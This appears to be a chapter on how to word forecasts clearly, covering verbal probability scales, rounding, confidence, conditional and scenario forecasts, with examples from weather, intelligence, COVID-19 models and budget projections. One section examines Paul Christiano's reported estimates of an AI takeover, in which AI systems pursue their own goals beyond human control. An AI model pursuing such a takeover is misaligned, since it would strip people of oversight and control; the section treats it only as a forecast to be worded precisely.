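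Susan Joslyn and her colleagues later tested more than 450 college students in the Pacific Northwest, according to *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts*. The students read a forecast and then answered how much of the time, and over how much of the area, it would rain. The forecast didn't include either piece of information, and only 43% of students in the first experiment correctly said so for both questions. Those who got it wrong were more likely to say they would take an umbrella or wear a hooded jacket, as if rain were certain. In another experiment, some students also saw the chance of no rain, and they were significantly less likely to make the mistake. Across all the versions in that experiment, 52% answered correctly, so writing "30% chance of rain, 70% chance of staying dry" is an easy improvement but doesn't eliminate the misunderstanding.

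Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest a longer explanation, which they didn't test. It would tell readers that at least a trace of rain falls on 3 of every 10 occasions when meteorologists make this prediction, and that the percentage doesn't refer to how long, where or how much it rains.

Patients can misread percentages in the same way. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told people starting the antidepressant Prozac that they had a 30 to 50% chance of a sexual problem. Many expected trouble in 30 to 50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist meant that three to five patients in ten would have a problem, and patients seemed more at ease once the psychiatrist explained it that way.

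### Rewriting a forecast until two strangers would agree

A forecast is clearly worded if two strangers who read it after its date has passed would agree on whether it came true. The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, needed questions this clear for a series of forecasting tournaments that began in 2011. It required each question to be precise enough for judges to record an outcome, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018). One question was whether China's economy would grow faster than a certain rate in a given quarter.

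An economist might start with a much vaguer forecast on the same subject and improve it in steps. The figures here are invented.

| Wording | What two strangers could still dispute |
|---|---|
| "China's economy will probably slow soon." | How much slower, and by when |
| "China's economy will probably grow by less than 4% in the first quarter of 2027." | Growth since the previous quarter or since a year earlier, and whose figures to use |
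| "China's National Bureau of Statistics will probably report growth of less than 4% for the first quarter of 2027, compared with a year earlier." | Whether a later revision counts, and what happens if the bureau publishes nothing |
| "There is a 65% chance that the bureau's first published figure for real growth in the first quarter of 2027, compared with a year earlier, will be below 4.0%. The forecast is void if no figure appears by 30 June 2027." | Very little |

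The strangers could agree about the event in the last row without knowing any economics. They could also agree about its probability, which was unclear in the other rows because they used the word "probably".

The forecaster has to settle these details before choosing the number, because each of them can change it. If every day has a 30% chance of rain and the days are independent, the chance of rain at some point in a week is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. Wet days tend to cluster, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 30%.

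A precisely defined event can still be less relevant to the reader than another event. A mining company that sells iron ore to China may care more about steel production than about official growth figures, even though the growth figures are easier to check. A forecaster can give probabilities for both, or pick the checkable event most relevant to the reader's decision.

### From "a fair chance" to official scales

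Once the event is defined, the forecaster can express its chance as a number, a range or a word. In 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to land at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. According to Friedman and colleagues, the chiefs agreed among themselves that the chance of success was about 30%, but wrote to Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant that the odds were favourable, and he authorized the invasion, which failed.

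Gray later regretted not insisting on figures. Kennedy might still have gone ahead if told the chance of success was 30%, but he would have known what his advisers believed.

Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, had faced the same problem ten years earlier. In 1951 his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay he proposed assigning numbers to a short list of phrases, such as about 75% for "probable" and about 93% for "almost certain", give or take a few points. He called the colleagues who were comfortable with numbers "mathematicians" and the others "poets".

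US intelligence agencies now have an official scale of this kind in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for their analysis.

| Expression in Directive 203 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Other organizations define the same words differently. "Likely" means 60 to 70% in the table from the National Weather Service's Birmingham office, 60 to 90% in NATO's intelligence doctrine and more than 66% in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). An official who reads both American intelligence reports and IPCC reports has to remember which definition applies to each.

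The ranges are also too wide for anyone whose decision threshold falls inside one. For example, "almost no chance" covers both a 1% and a 5% chance of rain, but a grower drying raisins with a cost-loss ratio of 0.03 should leave them out at 1% and protect them at 5%.

### How readers interpret words and numbers

A scale works only if readers use it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed eight sentences from US intelligence reports to 924 people, about half of them in Australia. One was a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. After each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the analysts meant.

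Participants saw the sentences in one of four formats. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the Directive 203 scale, and a third could hold the mouse over the word to see its range in a pop-up. The fourth saw the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

Wintle and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the overlap between a participant's range and the official one by the total span of the two. If a participant took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15%, that range overlaps the official range of 5 to 20% by 10 points. Together the two ranges span 19 points, so the agreement is 53%.

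| Format | Average agreement | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up hardly helped, mainly because people ignored them. Only 47% of those with the link clicked on it, and those who did usually looked up two of the eight sentences. People's best estimates also varied more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than for "likely" and "very likely", which is a problem for anyone warning about a rare disaster.

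The agreement score penalizes readers who give a narrow range, even when it falls within the official one. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 8 to 12% is well inside the official range but scores only 27%. The share of best estimates inside the official range doesn't have this flaw, and it ranks the formats in much the same order. Participants who saw the numbers in brackets could have copied them, but readers of a real report could do the same.

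In a similar experiment, psychologists gave 1,202 people in Canada and the United States an invented intelligence forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast gave the chance as a word, a range of numbers, or both. Everyone first saw NATO's list of terms, though some people in the words-only group saw it without its numbers. On that scale, "unlikely" means 10 to 40% and "likely" means 60 to 90%. But among people who saw only the word in the forecast, the median best estimate was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". About 11% of them answered roughly 50% and gave no range around it, which suggests that they hadn't translated the word into a number.

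People who saw numbers agreed with the scale much better, whether or not the word appeared too. Readers in Wintle's experiment coped better with words than the North Americans did, giving averages of 73% for "likely" and 29% for "unlikely" across all the formats. They may have been more interested, since they had signed up to hear about a research project, while the North Americans came from a commercial survey panel. In both experiments, numbers in the sentence itself worked best.

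A reader who sees "likely (60–90%)" could easily think that the range describes the forecaster's uncertainty about this particular event, when it actually defines the word "likely". A forecaster whose estimate is 70% can avoid this by writing "70%", or "likely (70%)" if the organization insists on a word.

### How much accuracy is lost in rounding

Replacing a number with a word loses information, even for a reader who has memorized the scale. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss using 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions in the IARPA tournaments between 2011 and 2015. They first calculated each group's Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. They then replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its verbal range and recalculated the scores. A forecast of 60%, for example,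 became "likely" and therefore 67.5%.

They also tried coarser scales. One had three equal ranges, to match "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence. Another had only two, because phrases like "we judge that" convey little more than that the analysts think something is probably true. The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became.

| Forecasters | Directive 203's words | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
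|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost by far the most accuracy from rounding, partly because good forecasters can often justify probabilities close to 0 or 100%, where coarse wording does the most harm. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says so. The expected Brier score is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, and rounding the forecast to q adds (q − 0.01)² to it. Rounding to 3%, the midpoint of Directive 203's "almost no chance", makes the score about 4% worse. With seven equal ranges, the forecast becomes about 7% and the score is 38% worse. With two ranges, the forecast becomes 25% and the score is almost seven times as high. By comparison,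 rounding a correct 65% to 67.5% makes the score only about 0.3% worse.

Rounding numerical forecasts to Directive 203's words reduces the average forecaster's accuracy by less than 1%. But this calculation assumes that readers convert each word back to the midpoint of its range, and many of Wintle's readers didn't. In practice, readers' misunderstanding of the words probably causes more error than the rounding does.

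The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the results don't show how finely anyone can judge events several years away. Within the tournament, Friedman and colleagues found that the benefit of precision didn't depend on short horizons or on particular regions and topics.

### Objections to giving a number

Many analysts object that a number looks more exact than their knowledge allows. Friedman and colleagues quote Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence and asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance when the analyst is relying on "gut feeling". In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council said it avoided precise numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend".

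The tournament results answer Lowenthal's question, at least for near-term events. Rounding away differences like the one between 60% and 70% made the forecasts less accurate, so those differences were meaningful. Superforecasters could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability on average, compared with the seven in Directive 203. Rounding also made ordinary forecasters less accurate, with a partial exception for their most extreme probabilities. Rounding those to the nearest of seven equal ranges slightly improved the score on the typical question but worsened the average score. The objection therefore has some force for extreme probabilities, such as 2%, given by inexperienced forecasters.

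Forecasters can also learn to be more precise. Those randomly assigned to an hour of probability training, or to a team, made finer distinctions between probabilities that proved accurate. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill.

A forecaster doesn't have to give a more precise number than the judgement supports. When the tournament's participants chose their own numbers, they used multiples of ten for 49% of their forecasts and other multiples of five for another 25%. A rounded number such as "about 70%" is still much clearer than "likely". Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that spent eight years adding numbers to its verbal probabilities, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members resisted at first, partly because percentages might look like scientific measurements. They got used to the practice, and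 the head of the project reported that they paid more attention to the judgements behind the numbers.

Another worry is that forecasters who use numbers will get credit or blame they don't deserve. Psychologists examined this in two experiments, with 258 and 601 people. An imaginary financial adviser either said that a stock was "likely" or "unlikely" to rise substantially, or gave a high or low percentage chance that it would. Participants then learned what the stock did and rated the adviser.

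Numbers had no general advantage over words. When the adviser had given a high probability, the format made no difference, whether the stock rose or fell. When the adviser had given a low probability and the stock rose, people were more forgiving of "about a 20% chance" than of "unlikely". But if the stock fell, they gave more credit for "unlikely". The researchers explain that "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, so people judged the adviser by whether that advice turned out to be right. "A 20% chance" draws attention to the possibility of a rise and is less obviously advice.

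An analyst who wants to inform a decision without making it has a reason to prefer stating the chance as a number. An adviser can write "20%, so I would not buy", which keeps the forecast separate from the recommendation.

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with national security professionals and found that those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. This removes one reason for keeping numbers from officials, the fear that a false sense of control would lead them to take bigger risks. It doesn't prove that the respondents made better decisions, since some risks are worth taking. When the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, however, giving numbers made overconfidence worse, especially among the weakest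 forecasters.

### Keeping probability apart from confidence

Probability is how likely an event is, and confidence is how good a basis the forecaster has for that probability. Most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and be highly confident in the figure. They might also give a candidate a 50% chance of winning a foreign election they had just heard about, but with very little confidence.

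Intelligence reports often blur probability and confidence. In January 2017, US agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. It included Directive 203's scale of probability words, but as Friedman and colleagues point out, its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers couldn't tell whether the National Security Agency thought this was less probable, or equally probable but supported by weaker evidence.

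The formula for trusting a forecaster's record also shows that new evidence changes an estimate less when the forecaster has more evidence behind it. Suppose two forecasters both say 60%, but one has evidence equivalent to 1,000 past cases and the other has evidence equivalent to 10. The event then happens in two of ten new cases. The first forecaster's estimate becomes (1,000 × 0.6 + 2) / 1,010, or 59.6%. The second's becomes (10 × 0.6 + 2) / 20, or 40%.

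Someone with a 50% decision threshold who must choose before the new cases arrive should act on either forecast, because both give 60%. Confidence matters if that person can wait or pay for more information, because new evidence could easily push the second forecast below the threshold but will hardly move the first.

A forecaster can therefore replace "60%, low confidence" with "60%, based on ten comparable cases; Friday's survey could move it to 40% or 75%", so that readers know why the number is uncertain and when it might change. Some forecasters instead give a range of probabilities, such as 40 to 80%. That is enough for someone whose threshold for acting is 30%, but someone with a threshold of 50% needs to know where in the range the best estimate lies, so it helps to give both.

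### A "high risk" of AI takeover

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

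The warning has a period and a fairly clear event, but "high risk" is vaguer than "likely". People call a risk high because the event is probable or because it would be terrible. Any passenger would call a 5% chance of a plane crash a high risk, but on Directive 203's scale the crash would be "very unlikely" at most. Christiano told the audience that it was hard to say what "high" meant here, but he put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow development and make a takeover less likely.

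A week later, in an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions that would slow them down. He also gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if development doesn't slow. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him giving "maybe 20 percent" for a wider set of harms.

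| Event | Period | Condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Three years | None stated | "High risk" |
| AI takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible | About 50% |
| AI takeover | One year | None stated | "More like" 10% than 1% |
| AI takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that would slow developers down | Significantly more than 10% |
| Superintelligence | One year | Development doesn't slow | About 33% |
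| AI misalignment stops people living normally, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | None stated | About 20% |

Christiano's percentages are compatible, so the differences between them don't show that he changed his mind. The 20% also covers harm that falls short of a takeover, so it should be higher than the chance of a takeover alone. The 50% covers three years and assumes the fastest development. A constant risk of about 21% a year would reach 50% in three years, which fits "significantly more than 10%". Christiano also said that much of the risk lies beyond the first year.

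It is easy to lose track of the period a forecast covers. Wilkins gives the 50% chance for "the next year or so", while Wells reports it for three years. A 50% chance over one year would be a far more alarming forecast than the same chance over three.

"More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" is also less exact than it looks. It fits any number above 5.5% if closeness is measured by simple difference, or above about 3% if it is measured by ratio, as people often compare small risks. Constantin (2026) quotes the whole phrase, but the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, includes only the 10%. Someone who would act on a risk of 5% or more has a reason to act if the risk is "about 10%", but the original phrase leaves some doubt about whether the risk is that high.

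None of these numbers replaces the "high risk" in the opening warning, which covers three years and states no condition. Christiano's actual claim could be stated more exactly as "about a 50% chance of an AI takeover by November 2029, if developers build AI as fast as they can". To work out an overall probability, a reader would also need to know how likely he thinks developers are to do that, and what the risk would be if they didn't.

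## Stating the conditions a forecast depends on

Paul Christiano's estimate of a 50% chance of an AI takeover depended on an assumption about the pace of development. If someone repeats such an estimate without its assumption, readers will mistake it for the overall probability, which may be different enough to change their decision.

### A flood forecast with and without its condition

Suppose a river town can raise its dike before spring for $1 million. A flood over the present dike would do $10 million of damage, and the raised dike would hold back any flood, so the town's threshold for acting is a 10% chance of a flood. A hydrologist puts the chance that the river will rise over the present dike at 5% if the spring is normal or dry and 60% if it is wet. The chance of a wet spring is 20%.

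The hydrologist announces "a 5% chance, assuming normal weather", and the newspaper drops the last three words. The council compares 5% with 10% and does nothing. But the unconditional chance of a flood is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16.

At 16%, leaving the dike alone costs the town $1.6 million on average, so it should spend the $1 million. Three-quarters of the risk comes from the wet spring, which the published figure excluded. Stating that exclusion would have warned the council, but it would still have needed the 60% and the 20% to calculate the total risk.

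In general, if exactly one of the cases A₁ to Aₙ must happen, the probability of an event E is

P(E) = P(E | A₁) × P(A₁) + … + P(E | Aₙ) × P(Aₙ),

where P(E | A₁) means the probability of E given A₁. Statisticians call this the law of total probability.

The formula also shows how exact the weights need to be. If w is the chance of a wet spring, the chance of a flood is 0.05 + 0.55w, which is above 10% whenever w is above about 9%. So councillors who distrust the hydrologist's 20% can still agree to raise the dike if they all think a wet spring has at least a one-in-ten chance.

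Epidemic modellers often reserve the word "forecast" for a figure averaged across scenarios and call the figure for each scenario a "scenario projection". Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, point out that projections can be combined into a forecast if they cover the important uncertainties and each has a probability. Without those probabilities, readers have to judge for themselves how likely each scenario is.

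### Which conditions to average over

Whether the forecaster should average over a condition depends on who controls it and who will know about it in time.

| Condition | Example from the river town | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Outside events | A wet spring | The average, plus the separate figures if readers may learn more before they act |
| Readers' own choices | Whether the council raises the dike | A separate figure for each choice |
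| Soundness of the model and data | Whether the river gauge is accurate | The average, with a note if readers can check the problem or a check is coming |

Nobody in the town controls the spring rain, so the hydrologist should publish the 16%. A council that can wait for the April outlook, like the builder watching the front, also needs the 5% and the 60%. Separate figures also help readers who disagree with the forecaster about how likely each condition is.

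Budget projections depend on interest rates, which most of their readers don't control. In February 2026, the nonpartisan US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumed that the interest rate on ten-year government bonds would average 4.1% that year. By 24 September it was 5.2%, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026), a press release from the committee's senior Democrat, Jeff Merkley. CBO had projected federal debt of 175% of GDP in 2056. At Merkley's request, it calculated that the debt would reach 222% if rates gradually rose to one percentage point above its projections.

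Merkley called that outcome increasingly likely, but one day's rate is weak evidence about the next 30 years. Given both figures, readers can decide how likely each path is. Someone who gives the higher path a 25% chance and the original path 75% would expect debt of about 187% of GDP.

### When the forecast itself may be wrong

Forecasters seldom list the soundness of their own reasoning among their conditions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that in this case the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The law of total probability then gives

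0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001,

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

The same correction would hardly matter to an ordinary rain forecast. Ord and colleagues compare a move from 10% to 10.001% with one from 0.001% to 0.002%, which doubles the probability. They also consider that a flawed argument might have overstated the risk, but when the stated probability is close to zero, nearly any alternative is higher. By the same logic, doubt about the argument should lower a forecast of 99.9999%.

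To estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, Ord and colleagues separate the background theory, the model built from it and the calculations. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model a 99% chance given the theory, and the calculations a 99% chance of being correct, the whole argument has about a 98% chance of being sound. Real figures are hard to find. Ord and colleagues use retractions of medical papers and dosing errors in hospitals as rough guides, and suggest that one mistake in a thousand simple calculations is a plausible rate. These cases are very different from a flood model, but they are enough to show that a claimed probability of one in a billion needs more support than a single calculation.

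The claim that the raised dike would hold back any flood depends on the engineers being right. If there is a 2% chance that they misjudged the ground and the work gives no protection, the remaining risk is 0.02 × 16%, or about 0.3%. This doesn't change the council's decision, but a hospital behind the dike that would move its patients at a risk of 0.1% should still move them.

The forecaster usually knows more than the reader about how the model might fail, so is better placed to average over those possibilities. A specific doubt is worth mentioning when someone can resolve it, as in "the upstream gauge may be reading low; engineers will test it on Friday".

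### Choices that belong to the reader

Suppose the hydrologist thinks there is a 75% chance that the council will raise the dike, and averages over that too. The chance of a flood becomes 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 16%, or 4%. The council sees that this is below its threshold, leaves the dike as it is, and so faces a 16% risk. The forecast was low because the hydrologist assumed the council would probably raise the dike, but the low forecast led the council not to raise it.

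An insurance company with no influence over the council would be right to use the 4%. Runge and colleagues observe that one organization's decision can be another's uncertainty. A vaccination recommendation is a choice for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention but an outside event for a hospital. The classification can also change over time. In reviewing 17 rounds of COVID-19 projections for US health agencies, they classed vaccination and distancing as decisions in the first four rounds. They classed them as uncertainties in the fifth, in May 2021, because the agencies by then seemed somewhat resigned to whatever people chose to do.

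Sometimes no averaged figure can be right. Suppose the council is certain to raise the dike if the published chance of a flood is above 10%, and certain not to otherwise. If the hydrologist publishes 16%, the council raises the dike and the chance drops to zero. If the hydrologist publishes 4%, the council does nothing and the chance is 16%. Any figure above 10% is too high, and any figure of 10% or less is too low.

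The hydrologist could publish a consistent forecast if the council responded more gradually. If the council's chance of acting rose steadily from zero at a forecast of 0% to certainty at 16%, a forecast of 8% would give it a 50% chance of acting, which would leave an 8% chance of a flood. But the council couldn't use that number to decide whether to raise the dike. It needs a forecast such as "16% if you leave the dike, close to zero if you raise it", which stays true whatever the council does.

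### Report 9 and the deaths that did not happen

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually known as Report 9. They simulated the epidemic in Great Britain and the United States under different policies. The figures below are for Great Britain and assume that each infected person would infect 2.4 others at the start of the epidemic.

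| Condition | Deaths |
|---|---|
| No control measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Isolation of cases, household quarantine and distancing by people over 70, for three to four months | About 250,000 |
| Isolation of cases, household quarantine and distancing by everyone | 85,000–98,000 |
| Isolation of cases, distancing by everyone, and school and university closures | 12,000–53,000 |
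| Isolation of cases, household quarantine, distancing by everyone, and school and university closures | 8,700–39,000 |

The ranges cover two years and depend on how many intensive-care cases the government would wait for before starting distancing and closures. For the United States, the forecast without controls or changes in behaviour was 2.2 million deaths.

These are single values under each condition, without probabilities, but the conditions suited ministers. With no action, raising the initial infection rate from 2.0 to 2.6 only raised the total from 410,000 to 550,000, whereas the choice of policy could cut it by more than 90%. An average over policies would have hidden the differences between them, which mattered most.

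The UK government announced a national lockdown a week later. Galanis, Di Guilmi and colleagues (2021) report in *The effectiveness of Non-pharmaceutical interventions in reducing the COVID-19 contagion* that people had already begun to keep their distance before the official measures, so neither part of the condition for 510,000 deaths held. The UK's official death count passed 100,000 in January 2021, far below 510,000 but far above the range for all four measures. By then the government had lifted and reimposed restrictions on its own timetable, so the model's most intensive policy was never fully tested either.

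Ferguson and colleagues forecast 510,000 deaths if there were no controls and people didn't change their behaviour, a condition they called "unlikely" in their report. Such a forecast can be sound even if far fewer people die, because when people act on the warning, the condition no longer holds. But the lower toll doesn't prove the forecast right, since someone who had exaggerated the danger could also claim that fewer people died because the warning was heeded.

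The model's parts, such as its assumption that 0.9% of infected people would die, are easier to check. Its results can also be compared with another team's because, as Ord and colleagues point out, a second independent argument reduces the chance that both are flawed. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020) also compared an uncontrolled UK epidemic with control measures. It projected 350,000 deaths without controls and 50,000 under the strictest lockdown, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's summary. The two teams agreed on the scale of the danger, although they could share an error if they relied on the same early data. In *CovidSim Report 9*, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon later published files for reproducing the original tables, and these received a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme for checking research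 code. The certificate is evidence about the calculations but doesn't show whether the assumptions were realistic.

The forecast of 510,000 deaths had a weakness as a guide to policy. It assumed that ministers would issue no orders and also that people would not change their behaviour on their own, which ministers didn't control. Ferguson and colleagues thought it "highly likely" that people would change their behaviour even without government orders. Ministers deciding whether to issue orders therefore needed a forecast of deaths if they issued none but people were cautious anyway. The difference between 510,000 and the forecast for each policy includes lives that voluntary caution would have saved without the policy.

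### The current-law budget baseline

CBO's baseline budget projections assume that tax and spending laws generally stay the same. In *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, the agency describes these projections as a benchmark for measuring proposed laws and says they "are not predictions." It makes sense to state this condition clearly because Congress controls the laws. If CBO built its guess about future tax rises into the baseline, members of Congress couldn't see what would happen under current law or how much a new bill would change the budget.

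In February 2026, CBO projected that the annual deficit would grow from $1.9 trillion in 2026 to $3.1 trillion in 2036. Someone buying ten-year government bonds would need a different forecast, one that allowed for possible new laws and court rulings. CBO's projections assumed the trade policy of 20 November 2025, under which higher tariffs would reduce deficits by $3.0 trillion over a decade. Treasury & Risk (2026) reported the $3.0 trillion figure with this condition and noted that the Supreme Court was about to rule on many of the tariffs.

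The Court struck those tariffs down on 20 February, nine days after CBO released the baseline. Fortune (2026) reported CBO's estimate that the ruling would add $2 trillion to deficits from 2026 to 2036. An investor who had given such a ruling a 50% chance should already have added about $1 trillion to the published deficits. By April, the administration had begun replacing the tariffs under other laws, and CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, put the net increase at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Fiscal Times' *Tariff Changes Could Raise Deficits by $1.1 Trillion Over 10 Years* (2026). Swagel added that higher energy prices after the Iran war seemed to be weakening some of the economic benefits CBO had expected. Congress could still use the baseline as a benchmark, but within three months two of the outside conditions it depended on as a guide to borrowing no longer held.

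Even "current law" needs a definition. *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, lists several ways the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) departs from the literal meaning. For example, CBO assumes that Congress will renew certain expiring programmes and that spending will continue even if the government reaches its legal debt limit.

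### Why "if A, then B" may not mean that A causes B

When a flood forecast depends on an event outside readers' control, they only need to know how likely a flood is if that event happens. But if readers can control the condition, they need to know how their action would change the chance of a flood, which a conditional probability taken from past records can misstate.

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 records, each for one town in one spring. Without sandbags, the chance of a flood is again 60% in a wet spring and 5% in any other. Sandbags halve the risk in both cases, but towns mostly lay them when the spring is wet.

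| Spring | Records with sandbags | Floods | Records without sandbags | Floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 180 | 54 | 20 | 12 |
| Normal or dry | 80 | 2 | 720 | 36 |
| All | 260 | 56 (22%) | 740 | 48 (6%) |

A town that lays sandbags has a 22% chance of flooding, compared with 6% for a town that doesn't. An insurer who knows only that a town has laid sandbags should use the 22%. But sandbags don't cause floods, and a mayor who decided not to use them because of these figures would double the town's risk.

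The two percentages mix the springs in different proportions. About 69% of the records with sandbags are from wet springs, against 3% of those without. To find the effect of sandbags, the researcher has to give the springs the same weights in both calculations:

- with sandbags: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 8%
- without sandbags: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%

This correction works if the type of spring is the only thing that affects both the use of sandbags and the risk of flooding. If towns also lay sandbags because their dikes are weak, the researcher has to account for dike strength as well.

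Lockdowns raise the same difficulty, because people in the UK had begun to keep their distance before the official measures. A simple comparison of infections before and after lockdown would count some of the effect of voluntary caution as an effect of government policy. Jamison, Bundy and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change*, examined voluntary changes and government rules separately, using deaths in 13 European countries. Report 9 built effects into its simulation as assumptions instead of reading them directly from such records. It assumed, for instance, that 70% of people with symptoms would isolate and that this would cut their contacts outside the home by 75%. Its comparisons do describe what each policy would cause, but their accuracy depends on those assumptions.

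A forecaster can help by choosing verbs that show whether a sentence describes past records or predicts the effect of an action. "Towns that lay sandbags flood more often" describes the records, while a mayor can use "laying sandbags would halve your risk" to decide what to do.

### Choosing the few conditions to state

A forecast with ten yes/no conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, more than any council will read. Runge and colleagues recommend choosing conditions that suit the forecast's purpose, and warn that large sets of scenarios take long to produce and are hard to interpret. They think the most useful design for decision-makers combines the options they have with a major uncertainty, because they can then see whether the best option depends on how the uncertainty turns out.

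Forecasters should start with the choices their readers are considering and give the probability of the outcome under each one. They should include choices they think unlikely, since a reader may be about to make one of them.

For outside events, a short calculation helps. The difference between the full forecast and one that assumes A is

P(E) − P(E | A) = P(not A) × [P(E | not A) − P(E | A)].

Assuming a normal or dry spring lowers the forecast by 0.2 × (60% − 5%), or 11 percentage points, which is enough to move it across the council's threshold. Suppose an upstream gate also has a 1% chance of jamming, which would raise the risk of a flood from 16% to 56%. That adds only 0.4 points, so the hydrologist can include it in the total without a separate line. The gate would be worth listing separately if someone could inspect it in time, or if a jam would leave the town a few hours to evacuate.

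A stated condition should also be something that readers can observe. Runge and colleagues note that some assumptions, such as how well a new virus variant evades immunity, may remain unmeasured even after the projection period has ended. "A wet spring" is easier to check, but it still needs a definition. The hydrologist could write:

"The chance that the river passes the present dike by 31 May is 16%. It is 60% if more than 100 mm of rain falls at the airport in April, and 5% otherwise. The chance of that much rain is 20%. If the council raises the dike by 31 March, the chance of a flood is below 1%. This forecast was issued on 1 March, and the next update is on 15 March."

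## Choosing between a central forecast and several scenarios

The hydrologist could give the chance of a flood for each of two kinds of spring. Economists who forecast inflation can't list the possibilities so easily, because energy prices, wages and interest rates can each follow many paths. They can publish one central path with a band around it to show the uncertainty, or several scenarios based on different assumptions. In 2026 the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, published a central forecast with scenarios beside it in February, scenarios alone in April, and a central forecast with scenarios again in July and November.

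### A central forecast inside a fan chart

For decades the Bank of England explained its interest-rate decisions mainly through a single forecast. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024) describes how the Bank produced it. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, wrote this review at the Bank's invitation after several years of unusually large forecasting errors.

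About six weeks before each quarterly report, staff updated the previous forecast with new data. They assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets, that oil and gas prices would follow futures prices (those agreed today for later delivery), and that the government would tax and spend as it had last announced. They then used models and a good deal of judgement to work out the most likely path of inflation, growth and unemployment over the next three years. The nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee, who set interest rates, added their own judgements and approved the result.

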